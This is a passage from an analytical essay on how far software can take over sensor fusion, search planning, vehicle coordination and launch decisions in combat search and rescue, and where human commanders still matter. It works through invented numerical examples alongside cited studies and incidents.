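Now suppose the crew's emergency beacon is transmitting from the same spot as one of the alerts. If a correct alert would produce such a match 80% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, a match is 40 times as likely when the alert is correct. Based on the camera alone, the odds that the alert is correct are 0.9 to 20, or 0.045 to 1. The match multiplies these odds by 40, giving 1.8 to 1, or a probability of about 64%.

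The calculation is simple, and software does it faster and more consistently than a tired watch officer. However, multiplying the odds by 40 is correct only if the beacon and the camera err independently. Suppose the fusion program assigns the beacon signal to the nearest camera alert. With some 20 false alerts scattered over the sea, one will always be nearest, so the program would find a match whether or not that alert was the raft. The probability should then stay at 4%, though the screen would show 64%. A milder fault, such as a position error that affects both sensors, might raise the match rate for false alerts from 2% to 20%. The beacon would then multiply the odds by only 4, and the correct probability would be about 15%.

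Researchers have also run into this problem of dependence in experiments. Venkat and Anjali sent the detector's 16 best image patches to a larger model on the ground, which scored them again. Recall rose from 45% to 54%. False alarms also fell on average, but unevenly, and the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause. Both models used the same pixels, so if the detector mistook a rock for a person, the larger model could easily do the same.

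Repeated alerts have the same weakness. Even with the second model, the system raised 0.64 false detections per image, or about 77 a minute at two images a second. Many would be the same rock in successive frames, so a program that counted each frame as fresh evidence would soon assign high confidence to a false detection. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports a far higher rate for one detector not tuned for the task, about 21 false person alarms per image in forest scenes where no one was present.

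A person contributes most to fusion by asking where the reports came from. An engineer can do this when designing the system, for instance by making the program record which reports share a satellite fix or a camera. After that, fusion needs little human help until something unusual happens.

### Authentication and decoys

A beacon match links an alert to a radio but doesn't show who has the radio. Suppose that in the same invented example the enemy has captured the crew's beacon and is transmitting from a decoy raft that the detector can't distinguish from the real one. The real raft now has no beacon, so it matches no more often than any other object without one. An alert with a beacon match then has less than a 2% chance of being the survivors. That is lower than for an alert with no beacon information, because the match now points to the enemy's decoy. The arithmetic behind the 64% figure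 was correct, but the calculation left out the possibility that the enemy had the beacon.

Authentication is supposed to catch an enemy posing as someone who needs rescue. American personnel who may become isolated file personal details in advance, including facts that an enemy would be unlikely to know. Rescuers who reach someone by radio can ask about these facts. Software can retrieve the file in seconds, clean up a faint transmission and compare the voice with a recording. A synthetic voice might pass the voice comparison, so rescuers have reason to ask questions that require a fresh answer.

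Authentication confirms who is speaking on the radio but not that the speaker is free, since a captured pilot can be forced to give the correct answers. A wingman who knows the pilot might hear that something is wrong, but this is unreliable because frightened and injured people sound odd anyway, and the wingman badly wants the call to be genuine. Radio contact can also be dangerous or impossible, because transmissions can reveal a hiding place and an unconscious pilot cannot answer. The commander then has to choose between waiting and acting on weaker evidence.

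*Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006) presents a NATO group's conclusions that deception made it very hard for an autonomous machine to tell civilians from military targets, and that interpreting sensor information took military judgement. People also fall for deception. During the F-15E rescue, American aircraft circled the wrong places to mislead human searchers. Adding a human protects against a decoy only if that person has information the decoy's makers did not plan for.

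### What reaches the commander

By the time the report reaches the commander, it may be a symbol on a map with "64%" beside it. The number is more useful than "possible survivors", but the commander also needs to know how old the position is, whether the sensors were independent, and whether anyone has spoken to the crew. People can check a precise figure less than they should, which is one form of automation bias.

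The map should also explain why an area shows no detections. The software would have reported almost nothing in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's night photographs, so a display that shaded all that ground as "searched" would mislead its users. A better display would distinguish areas where the sensors could have detected a person from areas where they could not. Software can make this distinction from the light level and camera type, provided someone has tested the detector in the dark.

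Staff add information that the map doesn't show. An intelligence officer may know that a patrol passed the spot just before the beacon went silent for six hours. That could make capture of the beacon the leading explanation, when it had seemed only a remote possibility. Someone must also judge whether a 64% chance of finding survivors is worth the danger to a helicopter crew, because the display can't determine this.

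### When the search finds nothing

Most searches have long stretches with no find, and search theory is the mathematics of learning from those stretches. It requires estimates of the chance that the survivors are in an area and the chance that a search of that area would detect them if they were there.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an area has a 70% chance of holding the survivors. Aircraft search it with an 80% chance of detection and find nobody. There were two ways for this to happen. The survivors were in the area and the search missed them, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Or they were somewhere else all along, which has a probability of 0.3. The chance that they are in the searched area is now

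0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.30) ≈ 32%.

The other 68% has moved to places nobody has searched. The next aircraft should probably go there, although the rest of the ocean may be so large that one aircraft can cover little of it.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed 80% chance of detection. If the survivors are lying still in dull clothing, or the light is poor, the real chance might be 30%. The same fruitless search would then lower the probability that they are in the area only to 62%, and the best plan might well be to search it again. A planner who relied on the 80% figure would send the aircraft elsewhere, probably away from the survivors.

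The recall figures from the experiments give the chance of detecting a person in a single image, but a drone usually photographs the same patch of water several times. If each image gave an independent 37% chance of detection, ten images would give a 99% chance. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, because whatever hides a person in one image tends to hide them in the next. The best way to find it is to fly over people whose positions are known. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) compared the predicted progress of a drone search with what the detector actually found, and the two rose at a similar rate in the flight it plotted.

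The US Coast Guard has had software for these updates for half a century. *Early Maritime Applications of Particle Filtering* (2003) describes its 1974 system and the systems the Navy used from 1972 to hunt Soviet submarines. Planners in both services started with a probability map that combined objective data with informed opinion. The Coast Guard's current program, the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS), dates to January 2007, according to Stone, Kratzke and Frost.

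SAROPS uses simulated particles, each representing one place where the missing person could be. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS)* explains that the program generates thousands of them from information its user enters, and can handle several scenarios at once. In one scenario the boat might have sunk near the harbour, and in another it might have reached the fishing grounds first. Winds and currents then move the particles. When a search finds nothing, the program updates every particle according to how close the searchers passed to it, which has the same effect as in the 70% example but for thousands of moving points. It also recommends a pattern for each search unit that allows for the drift, according to a U.S. Coast Guard fact sheet. *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman*, a page by Metron, the company that developed these parts of the program,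 credits SAROPS with leading rescuers to a fisherman who had spent almost 12 hours in the water.

Drones could take over more of the cycle. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026) combines drift prediction with several flight patterns and reports a success rate above 80% even when the drone starts 20 minutes after someone falls overboard, though large field tests are still to come. In 2020, the National Academies committee imagined small drones that would take off with search points from SAROPS while the boat crew was still getting ready, then send back weather reports that would update the program automatically. The committee thought this was well within reach.

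People are involved at both the start and the end of the process. At the start, they supply the scenarios. Arbeit (2013), in *Adaptation and Automation of Search and Rescue Patterns*, notes that SAROPS requires detailed descriptions of where the missing person was and how they were moving. These often come from a spouse, a harbourmaster or a wingman, and if every scenario is wrong, the program will plan a search of the wrong area.

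Someone has to act on the results. In *Decision Support for Planning Maritime Search and Rescue*, the planning program presents its plans to the search mission coordinator, the official who runs the case. Moving the search to the most likely remaining area is almost a calculation, so a coordinator should have a reason for overruling the program. In combat, moving the search may take the aircraft within range of a missile battery, in which case a commander has to accept the risk.

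In a military rescue, a commander decides when to suspend the search. The software can estimate the chance that another day's flying would find the missing person, but it cannot determine whether that chance is too small to justify continuing, particularly when the same aircraft could be looking for someone else.

### Do people interpret better than software?

The first claim in the case for human command is that sensor reports need interpretation. Some interpretation, such as search calculations and the routine combining of sensor data, does not need a person each time. A murder investigation in Germany is a harder test of whether interpretation needs a person.

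In April 2025 a man suspected of murdering a family in the village of Weitefeld disappeared, apparently into a large forest. Three weeks later a crewed research aircraft photographed the area. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 160 volunteers then searched 10,659 of the images for anything that looked out of place. They marked 405 objects, including barrels, tarpaulins and possible shelters, and police checked 238 of them on the ground.

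The researchers afterwards ran several programs on the same pictures. Programs that used only colour statistics picked up nearly everything the volunteers had marked, but less than 0.75% of the pixels they flagged were in the right places. The deep-learning programs flagged less and found under 30% of the volunteers' items, with a precision below 3.5%. The researchers attribute these results to the software judging each small region by itself. A tree stump looks odd in isolation, but the volunteers had seen many stumps and learned to ignore them.

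The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software. The volunteers' findings served as the answer key, so anything odd that only a program flagged counted as an error. The volunteers had also worked with colour masks from one of these programs, and nobody had tuned the deep-learning programs for forests. The photographs contained the context the programs missed, so a larger model that processed the whole strip of forest could learn to ignore stumps too, but the researchers did not test one.

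Human interpretation did not lead searchers to the man either. In August his body turned up in an open field about 200 metres from where the flight plan had ended. He had died in an underground water pipe, and heavy rain later washed his body out. No volunteer or program could have seen him from the air while he was in the pipe, but someone who knew about it might have suggested looking there.

Software can need much less help when the question is narrower and conditions are good. Venkat and Anjali describe earlier experiments by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, in which a drone combined thermal images from many angles to see past leaves. It found 38 of 42 people hidden in forests, with one false alert on its preset paths. But it flew at about 35 metres, at walking pace, over people who kept still and were warmer than the ground. A drone flying that low and slowly over enemy troops would be unlikely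 to finish the search.

The claim is true of only some context. When the context is in the images, as with the stumps, people have an advantage only until the software improves. But nothing in the photographs pointed to the water pipe, just as nothing in a camera alert or a radio signal shows that the enemy captured a beacon last week. A program with access to the intelligence reports could raise that possibility, perhaps sooner than a busy staff officer would. If the information exists only in a wingman's or a villager's memory, a person has to ask for it, and asking may matter more than any further analysis of the pictures.

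## Who should coordinate a force of manned and unmanned vehicles?

Once searchers have a likely position, several vehicles usually set off toward it, and they can easily get in each other's way. The second claim in the case for human command is that a mixed force needs one coordinator. This could mean that a single authority should settle conflicts between units, or that a person should work out which vehicle goes where. These two readings rest on different arguments, and it is possible to accept the first and reject the second.

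### What the force has to share out

A rescue that combines crewed helicopters, drones and unmanned boats has at least six things to divide.

- Airspace. A drone circling low over a swimmer is in the way of the helicopter that has come to hoist the swimmer up. If the rescue takes place in another service's area, the U.S. Air Force expects its coordination cell to work with the joint center to keep aircraft and gunfire apart.
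- Search areas. Two drones over the same water may find little more than one would, while nobody looks at the water next to it.
- Radio frequencies. The cell publishes a communications plan, which includes rules on when to limit transmissions. Crews on different frequencies cannot warn each other.
- Protective fire. The crews guarding the isolated person have to know where every friendly party is. In Libya in 2011, an F-16 pilot mistook a convoy of friendly rebels for the enemy and strafed it, wounding some of them. The rebels had a downed American airman, Captain Tyler Stark, with them.
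- Fuel. An airborne coordinator passes refuelling requests to the cell, which arranges them with the staff who schedule tankers. All the rescue aircraft have to be ready at the same moment, so one late tanker can hold up everyone.
- The handover of survivors. The Apache crew changed from boat to helicopter at sea. Stark went from the rebels to an Italian frigate, then to a carrier, then to Sicily.

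These affect each other. If a tanker is late, the hoist is late, the airspace stays closed for longer, and the drone guarding the survivors may run low on fuel before the helicopter arrives.

U.S. Air Force doctrine keeps a single line of authority but divides coordination among several people. An airborne mission coordinator relays messages and coordinates refuelling. A combat search and rescue coordinator filters information so that everyone has the same understanding of the situation. The rescue mission commander directs the forces near the isolated person.

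### Dividing tasks by bidding

Search areas are the easiest of the six to hand over to software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that boat A can reach the north area in 20 minutes and the south in 30, while boat B needs 25 and 60, and each boat will take one area. Sending A south and B north takes a total of 30 + 25 = 55 boat-minutes. Sending the faster boat to its nearest area seems natural, but it puts A in the north and B in the south, for a total of 20 + 60 = 80. The 55-minute assignment gets a boat to the north five minutes later but to the south thirty minutes sooner.

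A central program can compare two ways of dividing areas among boats and choose the better one. Ten boats can be assigned to ten areas, one each, in about 3.6 million ways, but standard methods find the best assignment without checking them all.

The boats can also divide the work themselves by bidding. The software on each boat calculates a bid for each task, the boats exchange bids by radio, and the boat with the best bid gets the task. The result depends on what the bids measure. If they measure arrival time, A wins the north by 20 minutes to 25, B has to take the south, and the total is 80 minutes again. If each boat instead bids the time it would lose by taking the other area, A bids 10 minutes for the north and B bids 35. The boat with the higher bid now wins, so B goes north, A goes south, and the total is 55 minutes.

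In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a bidding method they used in an experiment. Each vehicle picks the tasks that would most improve its own plan and bids the size of the improvement. Neighbouring vehicles then compare bids, the highest bidder for each task keeps it, and the losers pick again. This continues until no two vehicles claim the same task, which the method guarantees as long as the network connects them all. The vehicles need to exchange only their bids, not their positions or routes. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the method took less than a second.

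A division without conflicts may not be the best one. If each boat took one area and earned more points for arriving sooner, this method would lead them to the 80-minute division. A worse division may be acceptable for the sake of speed, but anyone relying on the result should first know that this can happen.

The lowest total may also be the wrong aim. Suppose the survivors are all in one area, and there is a 90% chance that it is the north. Under the 80-minute division, they wait an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes for a boat to reach their area, compared with 25.5 minutes under the 55-minute division. The 80-minute division uses more boat time, but it gives the survivors a shorter average wait whenever the chance that they are in the north is above about 86%. Software can calculate this too, but only if someone has told it to minimize the survivors' waiting time instead of boat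 time.

A crewed helicopter makes the choice of aim harder. If it can reach either area in eight minutes and the bids count only time, it will win whichever area it bids for. Keeping its crew out of danger requires adding a penalty to its bid, and the size of that penalty determines how much longer someone else may wait to spare the crew a given danger. An engineer could set the penalty months earlier, perhaps without noticing that it was a decision about lives. The commander has a better claim to set it and can change it when the threat changes.

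### What the commander adds

Now suppose the commander learns by phone that a fishing boat has picked up two of the missing crew. A helicopter can hoist them at a transfer point at minute 35, but only from boat A, because no other boat has a clear deck. The software doesn't have this information and still proposes sending A south.

If A goes to the transfer point instead, B has to search both areas. If each search takes 20 minutes and the trip between the areas takes 40, B reaches the north at minute 25 and the south at minute 85, 55 minutes later than A would have. Alternatively, the helicopter could come half an hour later. A could then reach the south at minute 30, search it until minute 50, and get to the transfer point, 15 minutes away, at minute 65.

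Once somebody enters the time and place of the transfer, software can produce both plans immediately. The commander first contributed a fact, which a program with access to the phone call might also have supplied. Choosing between the plans, however, depends on how badly hurt the two survivors are, how likely anyone is to be alive in the south, and whether the helicopter would be in more danger half an hour later, and the commander might reasonably choose either.

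### An experiment with a guided planner

Cummings and colleagues tested this kind of partnership at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published the results in 2011. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The bidding software assigned tasks and planned routes. Participants identified targets, approved weapon launches and could add a search task anywhere on the map. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, the screen prompted them to consider a new schedule, which they could accept, change or decline. They trained for half an hour, then ran three ten-minute sessions.

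Thirty-one people took part, but the analysis covers only the nine who reviewed the schedules when prompted. These nine changed about 30% of the schedules. The researchers compared the nine with a single "perfectly obedient" operator, who accepted every schedule in 27 sessions and never added a search task.

The nine people found up to 50% more targets, and over 20% more at every prompting rate. They also covered up to 30% more area at the two shorter prompting intervals, but made no significant difference at 120 seconds. They gave no measurable help with tracking, which needed fast, precise calculation and which the software managed 79% to 99% of the time on its own. They also did not destroy more hostile targets, because the software positioned the armed drone by a simple rule. People were useful for noticing where the vehicles should search next and when they should search an area again.

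The 50% figure is a best case. The researchers kept the nine for the analysis because they had performed better than the other 22, who ignored the planner or cooperated with it only some of the time. None of the nine had military experience, and the participants who did had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, so it is hard to know how serving officers would have done.

The planner also looked only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grew exponentially with distance, so a person could beat it by spotting an empty corner on the far side of the map. A planner on current hardware could look much further, which probably removes some of the human advantage, but it would still lack any information missing from the map.

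### What later studies found

The later research doesn't repeat the experiment, but it is relevant to individual parts of the arrangement, including the choice of allocation method. *MATE-BT* (2026) compared four allocation methods using five firefighting ground vehicles. With 25 fires spread over the area, all four methods finished in 101 to 104 seconds on average. With three large fires that required cooperation, the GRAPE method took 60 seconds and the others about 86. When fires arrived in batches, GRAPE was the slowest, taking 227 seconds compared with 156 for the fastest. So whoever picks the method needs some idea of how the mission will unfold.

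The evidence on human goal-setting comes from a tabletop puzzle. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people assembled shapes with a robot, and in one version they could influence its share of the work by speaking to it. A language model interpreted every request correctly, and all but one participant, who trusted the robot to optimise, preferred having this influence. In the version without spoken requests, only 31% of participants correctly identified what determined the allocation. In a rescue, this lack of understanding could matter more than the preference, because a commander who can't tell why a boat is going south will find it hard to judge when to overrule the plan.

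*Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a small study of 13 sessions in which people worked with several robots, offers some evidence for less human leadership. The robots dominated the conversations about coordination in five sessions, and all five groups finished the task. People dominated in three, and two of those groups did not finish, but people may have taken the lead because the task was already going badly. Neither side dominated in the remaining five sessions. The one group among these that did not finish had four coordinating conversations, about half the average, so talking too little may have mattered more than who led.

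### How many vehicles can one person direct?

One person can direct roughly one vehicle by joystick, but more by setting goals. In the guided-planner experiment, the nine participants were busy 44% of the time with four vehicles, or 11% per vehicle. Earlier research had found that performance can drop sharply when people are busy more than 70% of the time, which would put the limit at about six vehicles.

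This estimate is crude because Cummings and colleagues did not count time spent watching the screen, and much of the work came from targets and schedules, which do not increase in proportion to the number of vehicles. The number of decisions that must be made at the same time is probably a better guide. One person might manage twenty boats searching empty sea but be overwhelmed by three that reach swimmers in the same minute.

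Planners can therefore treat human attention as another scarce resource. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) simulates people who can each help at most one robot at a time, work better with some types of robot than others, and get tired. The robots can continue without help, but usually perform worse, so the software has to assign people to robots as well as robots to tasks.

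*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) reports a test of a similar idea with 20 people working in pairs. When a nursing robot failed, software chose whether the operator in the room or the remote one should help. Pairs finished significantly sooner when the software chose than when the choice was random. However, random choice is easy to beat, and a comparison with a competent human dispatcher would have been more informative.

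Bryan Clark, the Hudson Institute analyst who commented on the Oman rescue, calls the range between remote control and full autonomy the "messy middle". Seapower's *Analyst* reports his view that vehicles able to work with either a lot of human help or a little give commanders more options. He also thinks it is hard to build a force around them, because nobody is sure how much help a given mission will need. A unit with enough operators for the average hour of a search may have too few for the pickup.

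### Urdarbrunnen

Saab, the Swedish defence company, leads a project that applies this division of labour to combat rescue. *Urdarbrunnen* (Olsson, Nilsson and colleagues) describes a system in which a mission commander works with a team of autonomous aircraft.

A "Tasking Authority" begins the mission by entering the available aircraft and requesting the search. A program called the organizer selects those that can fly and carry a camera, then queries each for details such as its battery level. Another program divides the search area into strips that one aircraft can cover efficiently, and a general-purpose planner turns the strips into a schedule. The organizer releases unneeded aircraft, starts the search, replans if something goes wrong, and reports at the end. A safety pilot can take over an aircraft by radio.

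This first version is centralised. Later versions may give the aircraft more initiative by letting each one reserve tasks from a shared "blackboard". If an aircraft failed at a task, the task would go back on the board, and after repeated failures the system might stop that aircraft from reserving it again.

The project paper, written in 2023, gives no experimental results. Its scenario covers only the search, with clear radio links and no enemy threats, so the project had not yet addressed the difficult parts of a combat rescue. The paper also says that the Tasking Authority "could be a human", which leaves open whether it would be one.

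If the commander cannot change a technical default, the engineers who set it have made a command decision. Olsson and colleagues suggest that when one aircraft finds the missing people, the others can read this on the blackboard, abandon their search and fly home. This default makes sense in peacetime, but in combat the commander may want some aircraft to stay and watch for patrols, and others to circle elsewhere as decoys, as American aircraft did during the F-15E rescue.

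### The Black Hawks over Iraq

Human coordinators make mistakes too, and some have been much worse than wasting 25 boat-minutes. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviews how the military investigated the shootdown. (GAO is the audit office of the US Congress.)

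The F-15 pilots' job was to check a no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered, but the Black Hawks were already inside. The crew of an AWACS, a radar plane that controlled air traffic for the operation, knew that the helicopters had gone in. The F-15 pilots twice reported unidentified radar contacts to the AWACS, but nobody told them about the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews could not hear the exchange because they were on a different frequency. Each F-15 pilot then made one pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hind helicopters. His wingman could not identify them but did not tell him so.

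One organisation, the air component, was in charge of both the fighters and the helicopters, which makes the incident weaker evidence for the case for command. It had operational control of the fighters and tactical control of the helicopters. A command element aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the engagement, and the airspace rules required the pilots to report unknown aircraft to it, but they did not. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the command element to break off a different intercept. Officials told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots to hurry, since the helicopters posed no threat to them.

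This differs from the Gulf War example, in which the commander responsible for rescue did not control the helicopters. In 1994 the authority existed, but the people under it didn't share what they knew or follow the procedures. The Army's helicopter flights and the Air Force's operations were poorly integrated. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily air tasking order.

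Software could have helped by comparing the reported contacts with the electronic information the AWACS had about friendly aircraft nearby, and could have raised a warning almost at once. But the F-15 pilots also tried to identify the helicopters electronically and got no consistent response, and the Air Force could not establish why in a later analysis. A program that treated the lack of a consistent response as evidence of an enemy would have made the same mistake as the pilots, perhaps faster.

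Friendly fire is still a problem. On 4 December 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports the military's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) cites reports from several outlets that an unmanned boat carried the pilot to safety.

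*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) lists other recent cases. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and a US Navy cruiser shot down a Navy jet in December 2024. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* reports that one of the pilots shot down by Kuwait was also flying the F-15E that Iran shot down about a month later. These reports don't explain what people and software each contributed to the errors, so they are evidence against current methods of coordination in general more than against human coordinators.

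### Which arrangement does the evidence support?

For searching, the evidence favours having people set the goals and software allocate the vehicles. The evidence is not strong, because the main experiment was small and selective and the newer studies mostly concern other tasks. But software is well suited to the arithmetic of allocation, and people still have to choose what to count, whether boat-minutes, survivors' minutes or danger to a crew.

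The vehicles can be left to coordinate themselves when they can measure what matters and mistakes do little harm, as when drones divide up strips of sea. The commander's staff should still choose the task-allocation method carefully. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, tested six methods under 25 communication conditions. Two remained stable under all of them, while three others became unstable or unworkable as the links got worse.

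Bidding has a more serious limitation for protective fire, because it coordinates only the vehicles that take part. The Libyan rebels driving Captain Stark were not on any network and could not have placed a bid. Someone had to find out that they existed and tell the F-16 pilot.

There is little support for having one person work out every assignment, and the Air Force doesn't ask for that. The case for a single authority over the whole force is better. Two services may want the same tanker, or one may want to fire where another has a helicopter. Bidding can't settle such disputes fairly until both services accept a common scale of value. Neither service can impose that scale on the other, but the commander above them can set it for both.

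Other safeguards can supplement that authority. In 1994, any one of several people could have prevented the shootdown by speaking up, and an automatic warning would have added another chance to prevent it. Commanders could even let software block a shot when its records show friendly aircraft nearby, without letting it initiate one. The block would sometimes protect a real enemy, so a commander would have to decide when crews may override it. The F-15 pilots over Iraq that day would have lost very little by waiting.

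## Does better machine prediction make human judgement less valuable?

A commander with a good plan for every vehicle still has to decide whether to send them. The third claim in the case for human command is that this decision takes judgement, because data cannot determine how much danger a rescue crew should face to save a survivor. But people may rely on judgement mainly because their information is poor. If a commander can use software to find out exactly where the survivors are and how likely the enemy is to hit a helicopter, there may be little left to judge.

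Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2021) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that cheaper machine prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and so makes people more important in war.

### The economic argument

Goldfarb and Lindsay had already set out most of the steps in an essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). The argument has five premises.

1. A decision has four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information available, so it covers recognising a raft in a photograph as well as forecasting where the raft will drift.
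2. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper and faster, and often better.
3. No prediction settles what is worth having. That takes judgement, which they define as "the specification of payoffs". In a military operation, it means setting the aims and the limits, such as the rules of engagement.
4. When a product gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Cheaper bread expands the market for butter.
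5. In war, data are usually unreliable and aims are often disputed, so people cannot make most of the necessary judgements beforehand.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. If software can supply judgement, or something that commanders will accept in its place, better machine prediction could raise the demand for judgement without raising the demand for people.

Goldfarb and Lindsay anticipate this. They accept that when people can define exactly which action should follow which conditions, one judgement can cover many cases and machines can do the rest. So the argument depends heavily on the fifth premise, that people can seldom define this exactly in war.

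They expect the answer to vary by task. Machines do better where data are plentiful and the aims are clear, as in logistics, while people do better where data are sparse and the judgement is difficult, as in strategy and command. They recommend that people and machines work together where data are plentiful but the judgement is difficult, as in intelligence and planning. They consider automation risky where the aim is clear but the data are poor, because the software will pursue its goal using bad information.

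A rescue includes tasks of all four kinds. Scheduling tankers is a logistics task with good data and a clear aim. Deciding whether to search for another day can involve excellent drift data but a very hard choice. A drone that launches itself toward any beacon has a clear aim but unreliable data, because the enemy may have the beacon. A commander deciding whether to send a crewed helicopter past unmapped air defences has poor data and a hard choice.

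Lindsay later argued in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that AI works best within orderly institutions, and that armed forces adopting it will probably make their own procedures more institutionalised. Combat rescue, with its launch criteria and flow charts, is already more orderly than most of war, so it may be easier to automate than the general argument implies.

### A launch decision

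An example with invented numbers separates the predictions from the judgement. Two survivors are at the reported position with a probability of 0.64, the figure from the earlier example of a camera alert and a beacon match. If they are there, a helicopter will save each of them with a probability of 0.9, but it puts five crew at risk. A drone boat will save each with a probability of 0.75 and puts no one at risk. The average number of survivors saved is

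helicopter: 0.64 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.152

boat: 0.64 × 2 × 0.75 = 0.96

The helicopter saves 0.192 more people on average. (The 0.9 already allows for the chance that it never arrives.) If *q* is the chance of losing the helicopter and everyone aboard, sending it costs an average of 5*q* lives. The gain and the cost are equal when

5*q* = 0.192, or *q* ≈ 3.8%.

So if the commander counts all lives equally, the boat is the better choice whenever the chance of losing the helicopter and its crew is above about 3.8%. Without a boat, the helicopter is worth sending at any risk up to 1.152 ÷ 5, or about 23%. At a risk of 10%, for instance, the commander should send the helicopter only if there is no boat.

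Everything in this calculation is a prediction except the decision to count lives equally. Other commanders might give some lives more weight than others, which would change the highest acceptable risk.

| How the commander counts | Highest acceptable chance of losing the helicopter |
|---|---|
| All lives equally | 3.8% |
| Each recovery as worth two crew lives | 7.7% |
| Capture of a survivor as half as bad as a death | 1.9% |
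| Capture of a survivor as one and a half times as bad as a death | 5.8% |

A promise to leave no one behind could justify the second row. Every other crew in the region will hear whether the rescuers came, and may fly more willingly if they did, so a recovery has value beyond the life it saves. But the promise does not always favour the helicopter. If the promise is only to try, sending the boat also keeps it. The promise also covers the helicopter's crew, so losing them at sea could oblige the commander to launch another rescue.

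Fear of capture can change the weights in either direction. Suppose the survivors will be captured rather than drown if the rescue fails. Prisoners often come home, so a commander may consider capture less bad than death and accept less risk to prevent it. But if the captors are likely to torture them, or one of them knows the war plans, the commander may consider capture worse than death. If the helicopter's crew would be captured too, the same weight applies to them, and the limit returns to 3.8%.

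Suppose new software narrows the staff's estimate of the chance of losing the helicopter from 1–10% to 5%. Sending the helicopter is then right only if a recovery is worth more than 1.3 crew lives. Reasonable officers could disagree about that, and the decision now depends on which view the commander takes. Few commanders would find the decision difficult if the estimate were 15%, when a recovery would have to be worth nearly four crew lives, or 0.5%, when it would have to be worth only about an eighth of one.

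Better information about the survivors has a similarly mixed effect. If a drone confirms that both survivors are in the raft, the limit under equal counting rises from 3.8% to 6%, so at a risk of 5% the helicopter becomes the better choice. If the drone finds that the raft is empty and the beacon is a decoy, there is no possible rescue to weigh against the risk.

The example therefore supports Goldfarb and Lindsay only in part. Better prediction makes judgement decisive in close cases and unnecessary in many others. Whether commanders have more judging to do depends on how many close cases they face, which the enemy can partly influence. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to respond to good predictions by changing the problem. An enemy who knew the 3.8% rule might be able to keep the helicopter away with a single missile launcher near the raft.

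### Mission command

The commander who orders the launch needs judgement, and so do the subordinates who carry out the mission. Under mission command, the decentralised style that the US Army says it uses, a superior explains the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to achieve it. This explanation is called the commander's intent. A commander might tell a helicopter crew to bring both survivors back before dawn, but not if doing so would make a second rescue necessary. If the crew find a patrol boat beside the raft, the intent helps them decide whether to wait, go in or leave, even if they can't reach headquarters.

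Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI will concentrate decisions at the top when a commander can specify the judgement in advance, because machines will carry out the rule everywhere. They expect junior people to have to judge more often when the judgement cannot be specified in advance. Those people will need to check whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, and then decide what to do about it.

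In *Tolstoy's Complaint* (2025), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Theo Lipsky worries about a less visible kind of centralisation, in which every officer consults the same model and decisions that look independent in effect come from one source. He adds that models, like the deluded generals in *War and Peace*, find patterns where there are none, and that a lieutenant may trust the model over what a sergeant can see. He would restrict AI to frequent, simple tasks, teach officers to plan without it first, and sometimes give them deliberately faulty models in exercises.

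The faulty-model exercise seems a good idea, but the restriction to simple tasks looks too strict given how well planning software has since performed. Lipsky's point about a shared model applies even when the model is good. Twenty officers who each judge for themselves whether a beacon is genuine will make different mistakes. If they all rely on one excellent model, a decoy that the model misidentifies will mislead all twenty. Giving the model each commander's intent would make its advice less uniform but would not remove an error that every copy shares.

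### Would a machine have advised against it?

A related worry is that AI advice will make commanders timid. In *The End of Audacity?* (2025), Antonio Salinas and David Gioe describe three bold decisions that they think software would have opposed. At Marathon in 490 BCE, the Athenians left high ground to charge a Persian army about twice their size. At Gettysburg, Colonel Joshua Chamberlain ordered a bayonet charge because his men had almost run out of ammunition. In June 1944, General Eisenhower launched the Normandy invasion during a short break in a storm.

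The examples are weaker than they look, because nobody has tested any software on them and because people remember the gambles that worked. Salinas and Gioe acknowledge the second problem, citing Gallipoli and Operation Market Garden as bold failures. Their Normandy example arguably supports the other side. The Allies had Atlantic weather data that the Germans lacked and used it to identify a break in the weather of about 36 hours, so a better prediction made the bold decision possible. Eisenhower also had to weigh the consequences of delay, but a planner can enter those into a program once somebody has thought of them.

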